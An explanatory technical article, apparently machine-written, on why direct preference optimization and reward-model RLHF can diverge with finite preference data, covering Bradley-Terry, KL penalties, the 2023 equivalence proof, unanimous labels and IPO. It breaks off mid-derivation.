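# Why direct preference optimization and reward-model reinforcement learning differ with finite data

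## Two ways to train a language model from the same comparisons

Direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are two methods for adjusting a language model to human judgements. Both start from comparisons in which people read two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. In RLHF, developers first fit a reward model, a separate network that scores any answer to a prompt, and then use reinforcement learning to shift the language model towards answers with high scores. DPO fits the language model to the comparisons directly, in a single stage. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method and proved that under ideal conditions it reaches the same language model as RLHF. Real training data is finite, and many researchers have since studied how far this equivalence holds in practice.

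Papers on these methods call a language model a policy, written π. Given a prompt x, the model produces the response y with probability π(y|x). The reference policy π_ref is the model before preference training, usually after fine-tuning on good example answers.

### The comparisons

A preference dataset is a list of triples, each containing a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l (w for "win", l for "lose"). Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, released 64,832 such comparisons of Reddit post summaries. They sampled summaries of each post from several models, added the original poster's summary, and paid labelers to pick the better of two. Labelers are asked for a choice instead of a grade because people struggle to give consistent fine-grained scores, as Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found in *Fine-Tuning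 Language Models from Human Preferences*. In their synthetic tests, comparisons were almost as useful as scores.

Most pairs get one label from one person. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, found 3,217 comparisons with at least two labels in the Reddit data. Ziegler and colleagues sent only 5% of their queries to five labelers, to check agreement. Some public datasets do have several labels per comparison, though. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four of them, including PersonalLLM, where the labels come from reward models.

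A single label doesn't show how contested the choice was. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets with repeated human labels: MultiPref, with four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, with three to five. Leaving aside pairs where nobody felt strongly, annotators disagreed about the winner in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. Most of the disagreement came from taste (such as how long an answer should be) or vague prompts, and relatively little from mistakes. Developers commonly reduce even these repeated labels to a majority vote, so a pair on which people would split 55 to 45 can look the same in the training data as one on which they would split 99 to 1.

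### From choices to rewards

To get from choices to scores, both methods normally rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

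Equal rewards give a preference probability p of 50%, a reward difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The reward difference equals the log-odds of the preference, log(p/(1 − p)).

This restricts what people's preferences can look like. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, express the restriction as a condition on any three responses A, B and C: the log-odds of choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A must add up to zero. Suppose people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. Bradley-Terry then requires them to choose A over C 88% of the time. If the true figure is 75%, no assignment of rewards fits, even though the ranking A, B, C is consistent. Statisticians call this misspecification, which means that no member of the chosen class of models can reproduce the true probabilities. A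 network that is too small can also cause it, and more labels don't help in either case.

The reward model itself is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. Writing r̂ for its score, training minimizes the logistic loss

L(r̂) = −E[log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l))],

where E denotes the average over the triples in the dataset. When the two responses have equal scores, a pair adds 0.69 to this average. If the preferred response leads by 1 the pair adds 0.31, and if it trails by 1 the pair adds 1.31. Training therefore moves the scores apart in the direction of the label.

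The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Scores of 2 and 1 predict the same preference as scores of 102 and 101. Rafailov and colleagues therefore treat two reward functions as equivalent when they differ by some f(x), an amount that may vary between prompts but is the same for every response to a given prompt. Comparisons can't determine f(x), however many are collected, so a score of 5 on one prompt and 3 on another doesn't show which prompt got the better answer. Researchers fix f(x) by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that the reference summaries averaged zero.

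The missing constant doesn't matter in the reinforcement-learning stage. Adding f(x) to the reward of every response changes the expected reward of every policy by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

### Maximizing the reward, with a penalty

In the second stage of RLHF, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (typically proximal policy optimization, PPO) adjusts the policy to raise the following quantity, averaged over prompts:

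E over y ~ π of [r̂(x, y)] − β KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)).

The first term is the expected reward of the policy's responses. The second penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy, π_ref. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. The number β sets the weight of the penalty, so a smaller β lets the policy move further from π_ref to increase its reward.

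Training penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point because the reward model measures what people want only near its data. There it can be quite good. The larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues, trained on Reddit summaries, agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time on summaries of news articles, where labelers agreed with one another 66.9% of the time. But reinforcement learning searches for high scores, and a sufficiently thorough search will find responses on which the score is wrong. Stiennon and colleagues also trained a series of policies with weaker and weaker penalties against an earlier version of the reward model. People at first liked the summaries better, but with further optimization they liked them less, and eventually the model's predictions ran opposite to human preference. Ziegler and colleagues had already written that one purpose of the penalty is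 to keep the policy from moving too far from "the range where r is valid". The penalty also preserves variety by discouraging the policy from collapsing onto one high-scoring response.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid the cost of human labelers, they treated a large "gold" reward model as the truth and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As policies moved away from their starting point, the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. More comparisons raised the gold reward and made its later decline smaller. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance.

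How far a policy can usefully move thus depends on how much preference data there is. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a formula in which the achievable gain over the reference policy grows roughly as the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. In the paper's mathematical model, the comparisons give no information about the reward of a response outside the compared pairs, so choosing one yields only an average reward in expectation. All the gain must come from choosing well among the compared responses, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly with the number of draws. Once K exceeds roughly log M, moving further from the reference policy adds no gain. By this formula, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the maximum gain by about 12%. The model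 simplifies by treating rewards as independent across responses, whereas a real reward model learns about one response from others like it. Even so, the formula closely fitted the paper's experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons.

The KL penalty may do little beyond limiting how far the policy moves from its starting point. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's strength and found that the gold reward depended only on that distance, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping the run early. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings, and it comes from one synthetic setup, but it is a reason not to assume that the KL penalty repairs a bad reward model.

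### Measuring the penalty takes generated text

Written out, the divergence in the RLHF objective is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E over y ~ π of [log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))].

The average runs over responses drawn from π, the policy in training. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) stresses that evaluating it therefore requires samples from that policy. (The divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π_ref ‖ π), needs only samples from the reference policy, which developers can collect once and reuse.) In practice, this adds little work to RLHF, which generates text anyway. The usual implementation, described in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), takes the difference between the log-probabilities under the two policies at each token of a sampled response, multiplies it by β, and subtracts the result from the reward.

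Checking only stored responses can miss a large divergence from the reference policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference policy gives A and B 49.95% each and C 0.1%, and the dataset compares A with B. Training then produces a policy with 25% on A, 25% on B and 50% on C. The log-ratio at both A and B is −0.69, which looks like a mild decrease. The true divergence is about 2.8 because of C, and detecting it requires sampling from the new policy or knowing to check C.

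### What finite data leave out

The formulas so far have mixed two kinds of average. The population loss is the logistic loss averaged over the true preference probabilities, as if everybody had judged every pair. The empirical loss is the same expression averaged over the recorded labels. Theory papers such as *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) usually treat each label as a single random draw with the probability given by the Bradley-Terry model.

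If 70% of people prefer A in a pair, the population loss for that pair is lowest at a reward difference of log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. But if only one labeler saw the pair and chose A, the empirical loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so it has no minimum. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that a binary label amounts to a target probability of 1, which only an infinite reward difference can reach, and that this affects reward models as well as DPO. A network fits thousands of pairs with shared parameters, so similar pairs with opposite labels will partly offset each other. How much this limits the reward difference depends on the network and the data.

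Finite data can lack responses as well as labels. The support of a distribution is the set of responses to which it gives more than zero probability. In the example above, C is in the support of the reference policy but appears in no comparison. Coverage is the degree to which the data include the responses a policy might produce. Song and colleagues measure it by the largest ratio π(y|x)/μ(y|x), where μ is the distribution from which the compared responses came. If a policy gives 10% probability to a response that μ produces once in a million draws, the ratio for that response is 100,000, and even ten thousand samples for that prompt would have only a 1% chance of containing it.

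Full coverage is literally impossible in practice for language. Ziegler and colleagues had a model continue a passage by 24 tokens in one task, with a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows about 10^113 continuations. Their human data had 5,000 comparisons among four continuations each, so it covered at most 20,000 different texts. Any other text the trained policy might write is an unseen response, and its reward depends on how the network generalizes.

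Methods differ in whether they use such responses during training. Offline training uses a fixed set of responses, as when DPO is run on the stored Reddit comparisons. Online training uses responses sampled from the current policy, as when PPO generates a new summary and the reward model scores it. Online training does not require new human labels, and standard RLHF uses none beyond the original comparisons used to train the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues also tried collecting new comparisons from labelers as the policy changed. On Reddit summaries, people preferred the resulting policy to one trained only on comparisons collected beforehand 71% of the time. On continuing a text in a positive or descriptive style, the extra collection made no visible difference.

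In the standard setup, RLHF and DPO use the same triples, Bradley-Terry assumption and reference policy. RLHF fits a separate reward model, then samples from the policy during training and penalizes it for moving away from the reference. DPO puts the policy's probability ratios directly into the logistic loss and doesn't sample during training. The next question is when the two methods produce the same policy.

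## The 2023 equivalence proof and the conditions it needs

DPO uses a formula, known before DPO, for the policy that solves the RLHF problem. For a given reward, reference policy and β, exactly one policy maximizes expected reward minus the KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to express the reward in terms of its optimal policy, then fitted that reward to the comparisons.

### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

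Fix a prompt x and a reward r. Take the reference policy and multiply the probability of each response by exp(r(x, y)/β), which favours responses with high rewards. The products no longer add up to one, so divide them by their total:

Z(x) = Σ over y of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

The result is the policy

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

To check that π* is the optimum, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

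r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Now substitute this expression for r in the RLHF objective, E over y ~ π of [r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref). The reference policy cancels, and the objective becomes

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest at π = π*.

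Developers can't use the formula for π* directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. RLHF avoids the sum by sampling responses and adjusting the policy step by step. DPO avoids it because the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. The term β log Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it disappears from the difference:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β log(π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)).

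Applying σ to the right-hand side gives the probability that people prefer y₁, expressed through the optimal policy alone. The last step replaces the unknown π* with the language model in training and fits it to the recorded choices:

L_DPO(π) = −E[log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))].

This is the reward model's logistic loss with the score r̂ replaced by the policy's implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref). The loss requires four log-probabilities per comparison, one for each response under each of the two policies. Suppose β = 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the preferred response by 3 and lowers that of the rejected response by 7. Their implicit rewards are then 0.3 and −0.7, a difference of 1, and the loss on the pair has fallen from 0.69 to 0.31.

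Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred response y_w relative to that of the rejected response y_l, with a weight of β times σ(implicit reward of y_l − implicit reward of y_w). At the start, the policy equals the reference policy, so both implicit rewards are zero and the σ factor is 0.5 for every pair. The factor falls to 0.27 when the preferred response's implicit reward is higher by 1 and to 0.05 when it is higher by 3, so pairs the policy already orders correctly get less weight. When Rafailov and colleagues left this weighting out, the language model could degenerate.

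### In what sense a language model is a reward model

The subtitle of the DPO paper is "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", and its Theorem 1 makes the claim precise. If β is positive and the reference policy gives every response some probability, then for any reward function r, the RLHF-optimal policy π satisfies β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = r(x, y) − β log Z(x), where β log Z(x) depends only on the prompt.

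Adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to a reward changes neither the comparisons nor the optimal policy, so writing rewards as log-ratios between the policy and the reference policy doesn't restrict which preferences or optimal policies can be represented. Only one of the many equivalent reward functions has this form, and it is the one DPO uses. If two of them did, their policies would differ by a constant factor on each prompt, and since each policy's probabilities add up to one, that factor must be one.

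Conversely, any policy that assigns positive probability to every response is the RLHF optimum for its own implicit reward, even if nobody has trained it on preferences. Calling a policy a reward model therefore doesn't mean that its implicit reward is a good one.

Theorem 1 is also about functions in general, so the policy it requires can be any probability distribution over responses, including one that a given network cannot represent. The theorem also does not cover what a network learns from limited comparisons. A language model and a separate reward network could fit the same pairs equally well and still rate a new response differently.

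### A prompt with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and set β = 1. The table shows the calculation for RLHF.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Reward | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Reference × exp(reward) | 1.09 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Optimal policy | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Implicit reward | 0.55 | −0.45 | −1.45 |

The entries in the third row sum to Z = 1.56, and dividing each entry by Z gives the optimal policy. Its expected reward is 0.65 and its KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.20, so its objective value is 0.65 − 0.20 = 0.45, which is log Z. The reference policy's objective value is 0.20. A policy that always answers A has the highest expected reward, 1, but its KL penalty of 0.92 reduces its objective value to 0.08.

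DPO uses only the preference probabilities that the rewards imply under Bradley-Terry, which are 73% for A over B, 73% for B over C and 88% for A over C. The population loss is lowest when the differences between implicit rewards equal the log-odds of these preferences, which are 1, 1 and 2. That makes A 2.72 times as probable as B, since the reference policy gives them equal probability. It makes B 5.44 times as probable as C, since the reference policy already makes B twice as probable as C. The only probabilities that have these ratios and add up to one are again (0.70, 0.26, 0.05). The implicit rewards in the last row are the true rewards minus 0.45.

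### Preferences that no reward explains

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO on the assumption that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) proved in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the two methods agree even when this assumption is false. Their Proposition 4 requires only that the reward model's loss has a minimizer, a reward function that attains the lowest possible loss. Otherwise, the loss might keep falling as some rewards go to infinity.

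For any reward function r with RLHF optimum π_r, the reward-model loss of r equals the DPO loss of π_r on the same comparisons, because r and the reward implied by π_r give the same difference between the two responses in each comparison. Every policy with positive probabilities is the optimum for some reward. So if r̂ has the lowest reward-model loss, no policy can have a lower DPO loss than the optimum for r̂. The second stage of RLHF is meant to find this same policy.

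In the earlier example, people choose A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% and A over C 75%, and no assignment of rewards can reproduce all three rates. If the three pairs are equally common in the data, the best Bradley-Terry fit spaces the rewards about 0.72 apart and predicts 67%, 67% and 81%, which is wrong for every pair. With the reference policy from the table and β = 1, RLHF on these rewards produces the policy (0.62, 0.30, 0.07). DPO produces the same policy and the same three wrong predictions.

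The argument also holds for the preference shares recorded in a dataset, not just the true probabilities, as long as both methods use the same comparisons and a minimizer exists. If seven of ten labelers choose A when the population is evenly split, both methods will fit 70%. Small samples can make both policies worse, but the policies will still match unless one of the proof's conditions fails.

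### Four conditions

Putting the two proofs together, DPO and RLHF are sure to end at the same policy if four things hold.

- The loss has a finite minimizer. Azar and colleagues themselves dropped this condition, by considering pairs on which all the recorded labels agree.
- The comparisons connect every response to every other. Direct comparison of all pairs isn't necessary: in the three-response example, A against B and B against C would have been enough. If nobody had compared C with anything, however, any probability for C would have given the same loss. Azar and colleagues include a three-response case of this kind for a related loss, and coverage theorems, including that of Song and colleagues, examine it from 2024 onwards.
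- The two model classes match. For every reward function that the reward network can represent, the policy network must be able to represent the corresponding optimal policy, and the reverse. Theoretical work from 2025 and 2026 drops this condition.
- Training reaches the optimum, both in DPO and in the two stages of RLHF. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) measured how far real models are from it.

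The last of these papers used ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the preferred response the higher probability. The reference policy, β and the true preference probabilities determine the accuracy that perfect training would produce. Many widely used models fell 19 to 59 percentage points short of that accuracy.

The second condition fails when some responses are never compared, and the effect differs from a failure of the first. Every reward function with the lowest loss still corresponds to a policy with the lowest DPO loss, but there are many such reward functions and policies, and the proof doesn't determine which of them either method will find.

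It is hard to check whether the reward and policy classes match for real networks. A reward model takes a finished response and outputs one number, while a language model computes the response's probability token by token and must also assign probabilities to all other responses. A reward model might compactly express a preference that a language model can't, such as a preference for answers with a prime number of words.

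### The experiments of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. In their most controlled test, a model had to complete film reviews in a positive tone. They sampled four completions for each of 25,000 review openings and formed all six pairs, which gave 150,000 comparisons. They used a sentiment classifier both to pick the winner of each pair and as the true reward. Over 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every KL divergence from the reference policy. It did better than PPO even when PPO had direct access to the classifier's scores.

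That last result can't come from a better objective, because no policy at a given divergence can earn more true reward than the RLHF optimum for that reward. PPO must have stopped short of that optimum, so one of the four conditions failed on the RLHF side. The experiment also technically violated another condition, because the classifier always picked the completion with the higher score, and unanimous labels leave the loss without a finite minimizer.

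For summarization, the team used the Reddit comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues and the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. GPT-4 judged the results against summaries written by people. DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57%, each at its best sampling temperature (a setting that controls randomness in generation). In a human study with 272 responses, people preferred the DPO summary to the PPO summary 58% of the time. Both policies then summarized news articles, which neither had trained on. DPO's win rate against the reference summaries was 36%, and PPO's was 26%.

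The comparison on dialogue was less direct. Rafailov and colleagues trained their DPO policy from the base model Pythia-2.8B, and they couldn't get an existing PPO-trained model to beat even that base model. They instead compared DPO with a method that sampled 128 responses from a fine-tuned model and kept the one that a learned reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well or better, with much less computation per answer. The original reference model for this dataset was unavailable, so they fine-tuned their own on the preferred responses.

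These results made a good case for DPO as a practical method in 2023, since it was simpler than PPO and had needed almost no tuning, but they are weak evidence for the equivalence. Two methods that reached the same optimum would produce the same summaries on average, and the four-point gap could come from the PPO implementation, the settings, or how each model generalizes. The larger, ten-point gap on news articles comes from only one pair of trained policies and an automated judge.

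The paper ended with questions that the proof couldn't settle. One was how a DPO policy behaves on unfamiliar inputs compared with a policy trained against an explicit reward model, for which the news test gave only initial evidence. Another was what over-optimization looks like without a separate reward model to exploit. The team had noticed a slight decline in DPO's dialogue win rate late in training and wondered whether this was an example of over-optimization.

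### Does the RLHF optimum have to favour the preferred response?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that the proof hides a further condition. Their argument uses the log-odds of the preferred response against the rejected one, δ = log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x). By the formula for the optimal policy,

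δ* = δ_ref + (r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))/β.

If the reference policy strongly favours the rejected response, δ_ref is very negative, and the reward difference may be too small to bring δ* above zero. In that case, the RLHF optimum still gives the rejected response the higher probability. Yang and colleagues claim that DPO and RLHF optimize equivalent objectives if and only if δ* is positive for every pair in the dataset.

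A single pair is enough to test this. Let the log-odds under the reference policy be −3.4, the reward difference 0.2 and β = 0.1. The reward adds 0.2/0.1 = 2, so the RLHF optimum has log-odds of −1.4. For DPO, a reward difference of 0.2 means that 55% of people prefer y_w. The population loss on the pair is

−0.55 log σ(u) − 0.45 log σ(−u), with u = β(δ − δ_ref).

It is lowest at u = 0.2, which again gives δ = −1.4. Between these two responses, the reference policy chooses the preferred one 3% of the time, and both optima choose it 20% of the time. Both optima still favour the response most people reject, because the penalty keeps them close to a reference policy that strongly favours it. The two methods therefore agree here even though the proposed condition fails.

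Yang and colleagues accept much of this in their appendices. They write that the substitution behind DPO is valid whatever the sign of δ*, and that RLHF also favours the rejected response in such cases. Their proof that the condition is necessary depends on a different loss from the one above. They start at the RLHF optimum, raise the log-odds of the preferred response slightly, and find that the DPO loss falls. The loss falls only if every label favours y_w. With the true 55–45 split, the 45% of labels that favour the other response would make it rise.

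With one-sided labels, the same step also shows a difference between the methods when δ* is positive. If the reference log-odds in the example are changed to 0, the RLHF optimum is at +2 and the condition holds, but a DPO loss built from one-sided labels still falls as the log-odds go past 2. The sign of δ* therefore doesn't determine whether the methods agree, since they agree for either sign with population preferences and the proof shows a difference for either sign with one-sided labels.

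Most pairs in practice have a single label, so one-sided labels are normal. But this difference is between DPO trained on recorded labels and RLHF trained on the true reward, and a fair comparison has to give both methods the same data. Developers don't have the true reward, so they have to learn one from the same labels, and an unrestricted reward model has no finite minimizer on those labels either.

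The warning still holds that the DPO loss can fall while the policy continues to favour the rejected response. In the example, the loss on a pair labelled in favour of y_w starts at 0.69 and has to drop below 0.54 before the preferred response becomes more probable. If the reference log-odds were −47, it would have to drop below 0.01. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* had already made this point in 2024, and found that DPO rarely reverses the reference policy's ranking of a pair. It also found that even perfect training on true preferences can leave some pairs in the wrong order.

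Yang and colleagues add that policies get stuck at negative log-odds because the training signal fades as the log-odds approach zero. How much it fades depends on the starting log-odds. If they start at −3.4, the σ factor in the gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.42 by the time the two responses are equally probable, which is hardly an obstacle. If they start at −47, it falls to about 0.01.

Such extreme starting points occur in practice. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a standard preference dataset, Yang and colleagues report that reference log-odds have a standard deviation of about 47, and that their condition fails on 45.5% of pairs at β = 0.1. Part of this spread may be due to length more than quality, because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens and longer answers usually have much lower totals. The 45.5% also depends on the scale of the rewards. The average reward term, which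 is the reward difference divided by β, was only 0.20. This corresponds to a reward difference of 0.02, or a preference of 50.5% under Bradley-Terry. If the underlying scores aren't in log-odds units, the true failure rate could be quite different.

The authors' practical argument doesn't depend on the theorem. Someone who trains on preferences presumably wants the preferred answers to become more likely than the rejected ones, and DPO doesn't guarantee this. The authors argue that the trade-off is explicit in RLHF, so a developer who dislikes the result can weaken the penalty or improve the reward model, whereas a DPO loss curve doesn't show the problem. They are right about the loss curve, but developers can compute the log-odds directly for either method and can lower β in DPO too. In the example, halving β to 0.05 moves the optimal log-odds for both methods from −1.4 to +0.6.

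Their remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), changes the objective. It adds to the RLHF objective a reward for high log-odds on the recorded pairs, with weight γ. From this they derive a DPO-like loss that subtracts a margin from the difference in implicit rewards:

−E[log σ(β(δ − δ_ref) − m)], with m = γ(1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x)).

In the example, a margin of 0.2 would move the optimum from −1.4 to +0.6. With γ = 0 the method is ordinary DPO, and with a large enough γ the optimum favours the preferred response on every pair. The margin approximates one that depends on the optimal policy's probabilities, which are unknown. The authors' error bound requires γ to be smaller than β times the lowest reference probability of any response in the data. A 300-token response with an average token probability of one half has a total probability of about 10⁻⁹⁰, so the γ of 0.25 in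 their experiments is far above this limit. They reply that the ranking guarantee concerns the CPO loss itself and doesn't need the approximation to be accurate. A second version, E-CPOC, imposes a minimum log-odds on each pair as a hard constraint, but they haven't tested it yet.

CPO did somewhat better than DPO on standard benchmarks. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user queries, was 32.6%, against 28.9% for DPO, with an uncertainty of about two points on each figure. On AlpacaEval 2, another test of answers to user queries, the win rates were 25.2% for CPO and 24.6% for DPO. The advantage was much larger when the researchers deliberately damaged the reference policy by fine-tuning it on the rejected responses from 20% to 40% of the data, and then trained on the remaining pairs. DPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was then between 15% and 17%, and CPO's was between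 24% and 28%. A bad reference policy is a problem for DPO, and a margin helps. None of these comparisons includes a policy trained with RLHF, so they don't show whether RLHF would have done better from the same damaged starting point.

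## Late 2023: unanimous preferences cancel the pull towards the reference policy

The equivalence proof requires a loss with a finite minimizer, which ordinary preference data often don't provide. In October 2023, Azar and colleagues showed that when everyone prefers the same response in a pair, the reward difference that fits this preference is infinite, and the probability of the rejected response falls to zero however large β is. With only a few labels per pair, the labels can be unanimous even when people disagree. Azar and colleagues proposed a different loss, identity preference optimization (IPO), whose solution stays finite.

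### A general objective

Their argument starts from an objective they call ΨPO (Ψ is the Greek letter psi). For a single prompt, the policy maximizes

E over y ~ π and y′ ~ μ of [Ψ(p(y ≻ y′))] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here p(y ≻ y′) is the share of people who prefer y to y′, and μ is the distribution from which the compared responses came. Ψ is any non-decreasing function that turns a preference share into a value. Each response y therefore earns an average value g(y) against opponents drawn from μ. The optimal policy has the same form as in RLHF, with g(y) in place of the reward:

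π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(g(y)/β).

RLHF and DPO correspond to one choice of Ψ, the log-odds log(p/(1 − p)). Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds of y against y′ equal r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ gives r(y) minus a constant that doesn't depend on y, so the constant doesn't affect the optimal policy. If Bradley-Terry holds, the RLHF, DPO and log-odds objectives therefore have the same optimum.

If the Bradley-Terry model doesn't hold, DPO and RLHF still agree with each other, by Proposition 4 above, but ΨPO with log-odds can differ slightly from both. In the earlier example with preferences of 73%, 73% and 75%, the best Bradley-Terry fit spaces the rewards 0.72 apart, while averaging the log-odds over three equally common responses spaces them 0.70 apart.

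Azar and colleagues wrote the objective this way to highlight the shape of the log-odds function. Raising a preference share from 50% to 73% adds about 1 to the log-odds, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.6%. As the share approaches 100%, the log-odds grow without limit.

### Why β stops mattering

For two responses, the formula for the optimal policy gives

π*(y₂)/π*(y₁) = (π_ref(y₂)/π_ref(y₁)) × exp(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

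If everyone prefers y₁ to y₂, the reward difference is infinite. Dividing it by β leaves it infinite, so the policy gives y₂ zero probability.

Azar and colleagues add that the penalty gets weaker as preferences approach unanimity. When β is large, it weakens slowly, so nearly unanimous preferences have a much smaller effect on the policy than unanimous ones. For example, if the reference policy gives the two responses equal probability and β = 10, the optimal policy gives y₁ a probability of 0.61 when 99% of people prefer it, and 0.67 when 99.9% do. For that probability to reach 0.99, only about one person in 10²⁰ could disagree.

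Although somebody in a large population will usually dissent, a small set of labels can easily be unanimous. If 80% of people prefer y₁, three independent labellers will all choose it with probability 0.8³, or about 0.51. A single label is always unanimous, and in this example it has a one in five chance of going to the response that most people don't prefer.

### Ford's condition for finite rewards

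Statisticians knew of this problem long before language models. In 1957, the mathematician L. R. Ford Jr. gave the condition under which Bradley-Terry rewards have a finite estimate that is unique up to a constant. In a graph where each response is a point and each recorded comparison is an arrow from the winner to the loser, such an estimate exists exactly when the graph is strongly connected, meaning that one can follow the arrows from any response to any other.

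To see why, suppose some group of responses has never lost to a response outside the group. Adding the same amount to all of the group's rewards leaves the differences within the group unchanged. It also improves the prediction for every comparison the group has won against outsiders. The loss therefore keeps falling as the group's rewards rise, and there is no finite minimum. (If the group has never met an outsider at all, the loss stays flat, and the estimate isn't unique.)

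If each response has its own free parameter, a prompt with one labelled pair never meets the condition, because it has a single arrow and no path back. Ten labels that all point the same way don't meet it either, and neither does a consistent ranking of four responses, because the top one never loses. The estimate is finite only when labels conflict, as when two labelers disagree about a pair, or when there is a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. For a cycle with one label per pair, the best-fitting rewards are all equal, and DPO returns the reference policy.

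Collecting more labels per pair helps, but slowly. If 80% of people prefer y₁, it takes about 14 labels to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one vote for each response, and about 300 if 99% prefer it.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) proved the corresponding result for policies in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that each response has its own parameter. Then, for any positive β, the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's is infinitely larger at every global minimum of the DPO loss than under the reference policy. They consider these assumptions close to practice, since datasets usually have one or a few labels per pair, while policies can have billions of parameters.

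Real networks share parameters across pairs. If a model scores responses by a weighted sum of features, and some choice of weights orders every recorded pair correctly, then multiplying those weights by ever larger numbers keeps lowering the loss. A network large enough to memorize its training labels can keep lowering its loss in much the same way.

β also matters more during training than at the end point. As Fisch and colleagues note, it can limit how fast the optimizer approaches the degenerate solution, but it doesn't change the solution. Take a pair with one label, and suppose training stops when the loss on that pair has fallen from 0.69 to 0.01. The difference in implicit rewards is then 4.6. With β = 0.1, the log-odds of the preferred response have risen by 46, but with β = 10 they have risen by only 0.46. A developer who stops at a given loss can therefore still use β to control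 how far the policy moves.

### How IPO bounds the target

IPO replaces the log-odds with a function that can't exceed 1. Azar and colleagues set Ψ(p) = p, the identity function, so that g(y) becomes the average win rate of y against opponents from μ. For any two responses, write

h(y, y′) = log(π(y)/π(y′)) − log(π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)),

which is how much training has raised the log-odds of y against y′. At the new optimum, h(y, y′) = (g(y) − g(y′))/β. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so h can never exceed 1/β.

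One could estimate the win rates and then run reinforcement learning on them, but Azar and colleagues wanted a loss that works directly on labelled pairs, as DPO's does. They begin with the squared difference between h(y, y′) and its target value. The win rates in that target are unknown, so they substitute a single label I, which is 1 if the labeler preferred y and 0 otherwise:

E[(h(y, y′) − I/β)²].

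For a particular pair, the average label is p(y ≻ y′), not the difference in win rates. Substituting the label for that difference still works on average because y and y′ are independent draws from μ, and h is a term for y minus the same term for y′. Each response's term is therefore paired with labels from comparisons against random responses, and those labels average to its win rate. Azar and colleagues prove that the two losses differ only by a constant.

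Each recorded comparison contributes twice, once in each order. With the preferred response first, the target for h is 1/β. With the rejected response first, the target is 0. The average of the two squared errors is

½[(h(y_w, y_l) − 1/β)² + h(y_w, y_l)²] = (h(y_w, y_l) − 1/(2β))² + a constant.

The IPO loss is therefore

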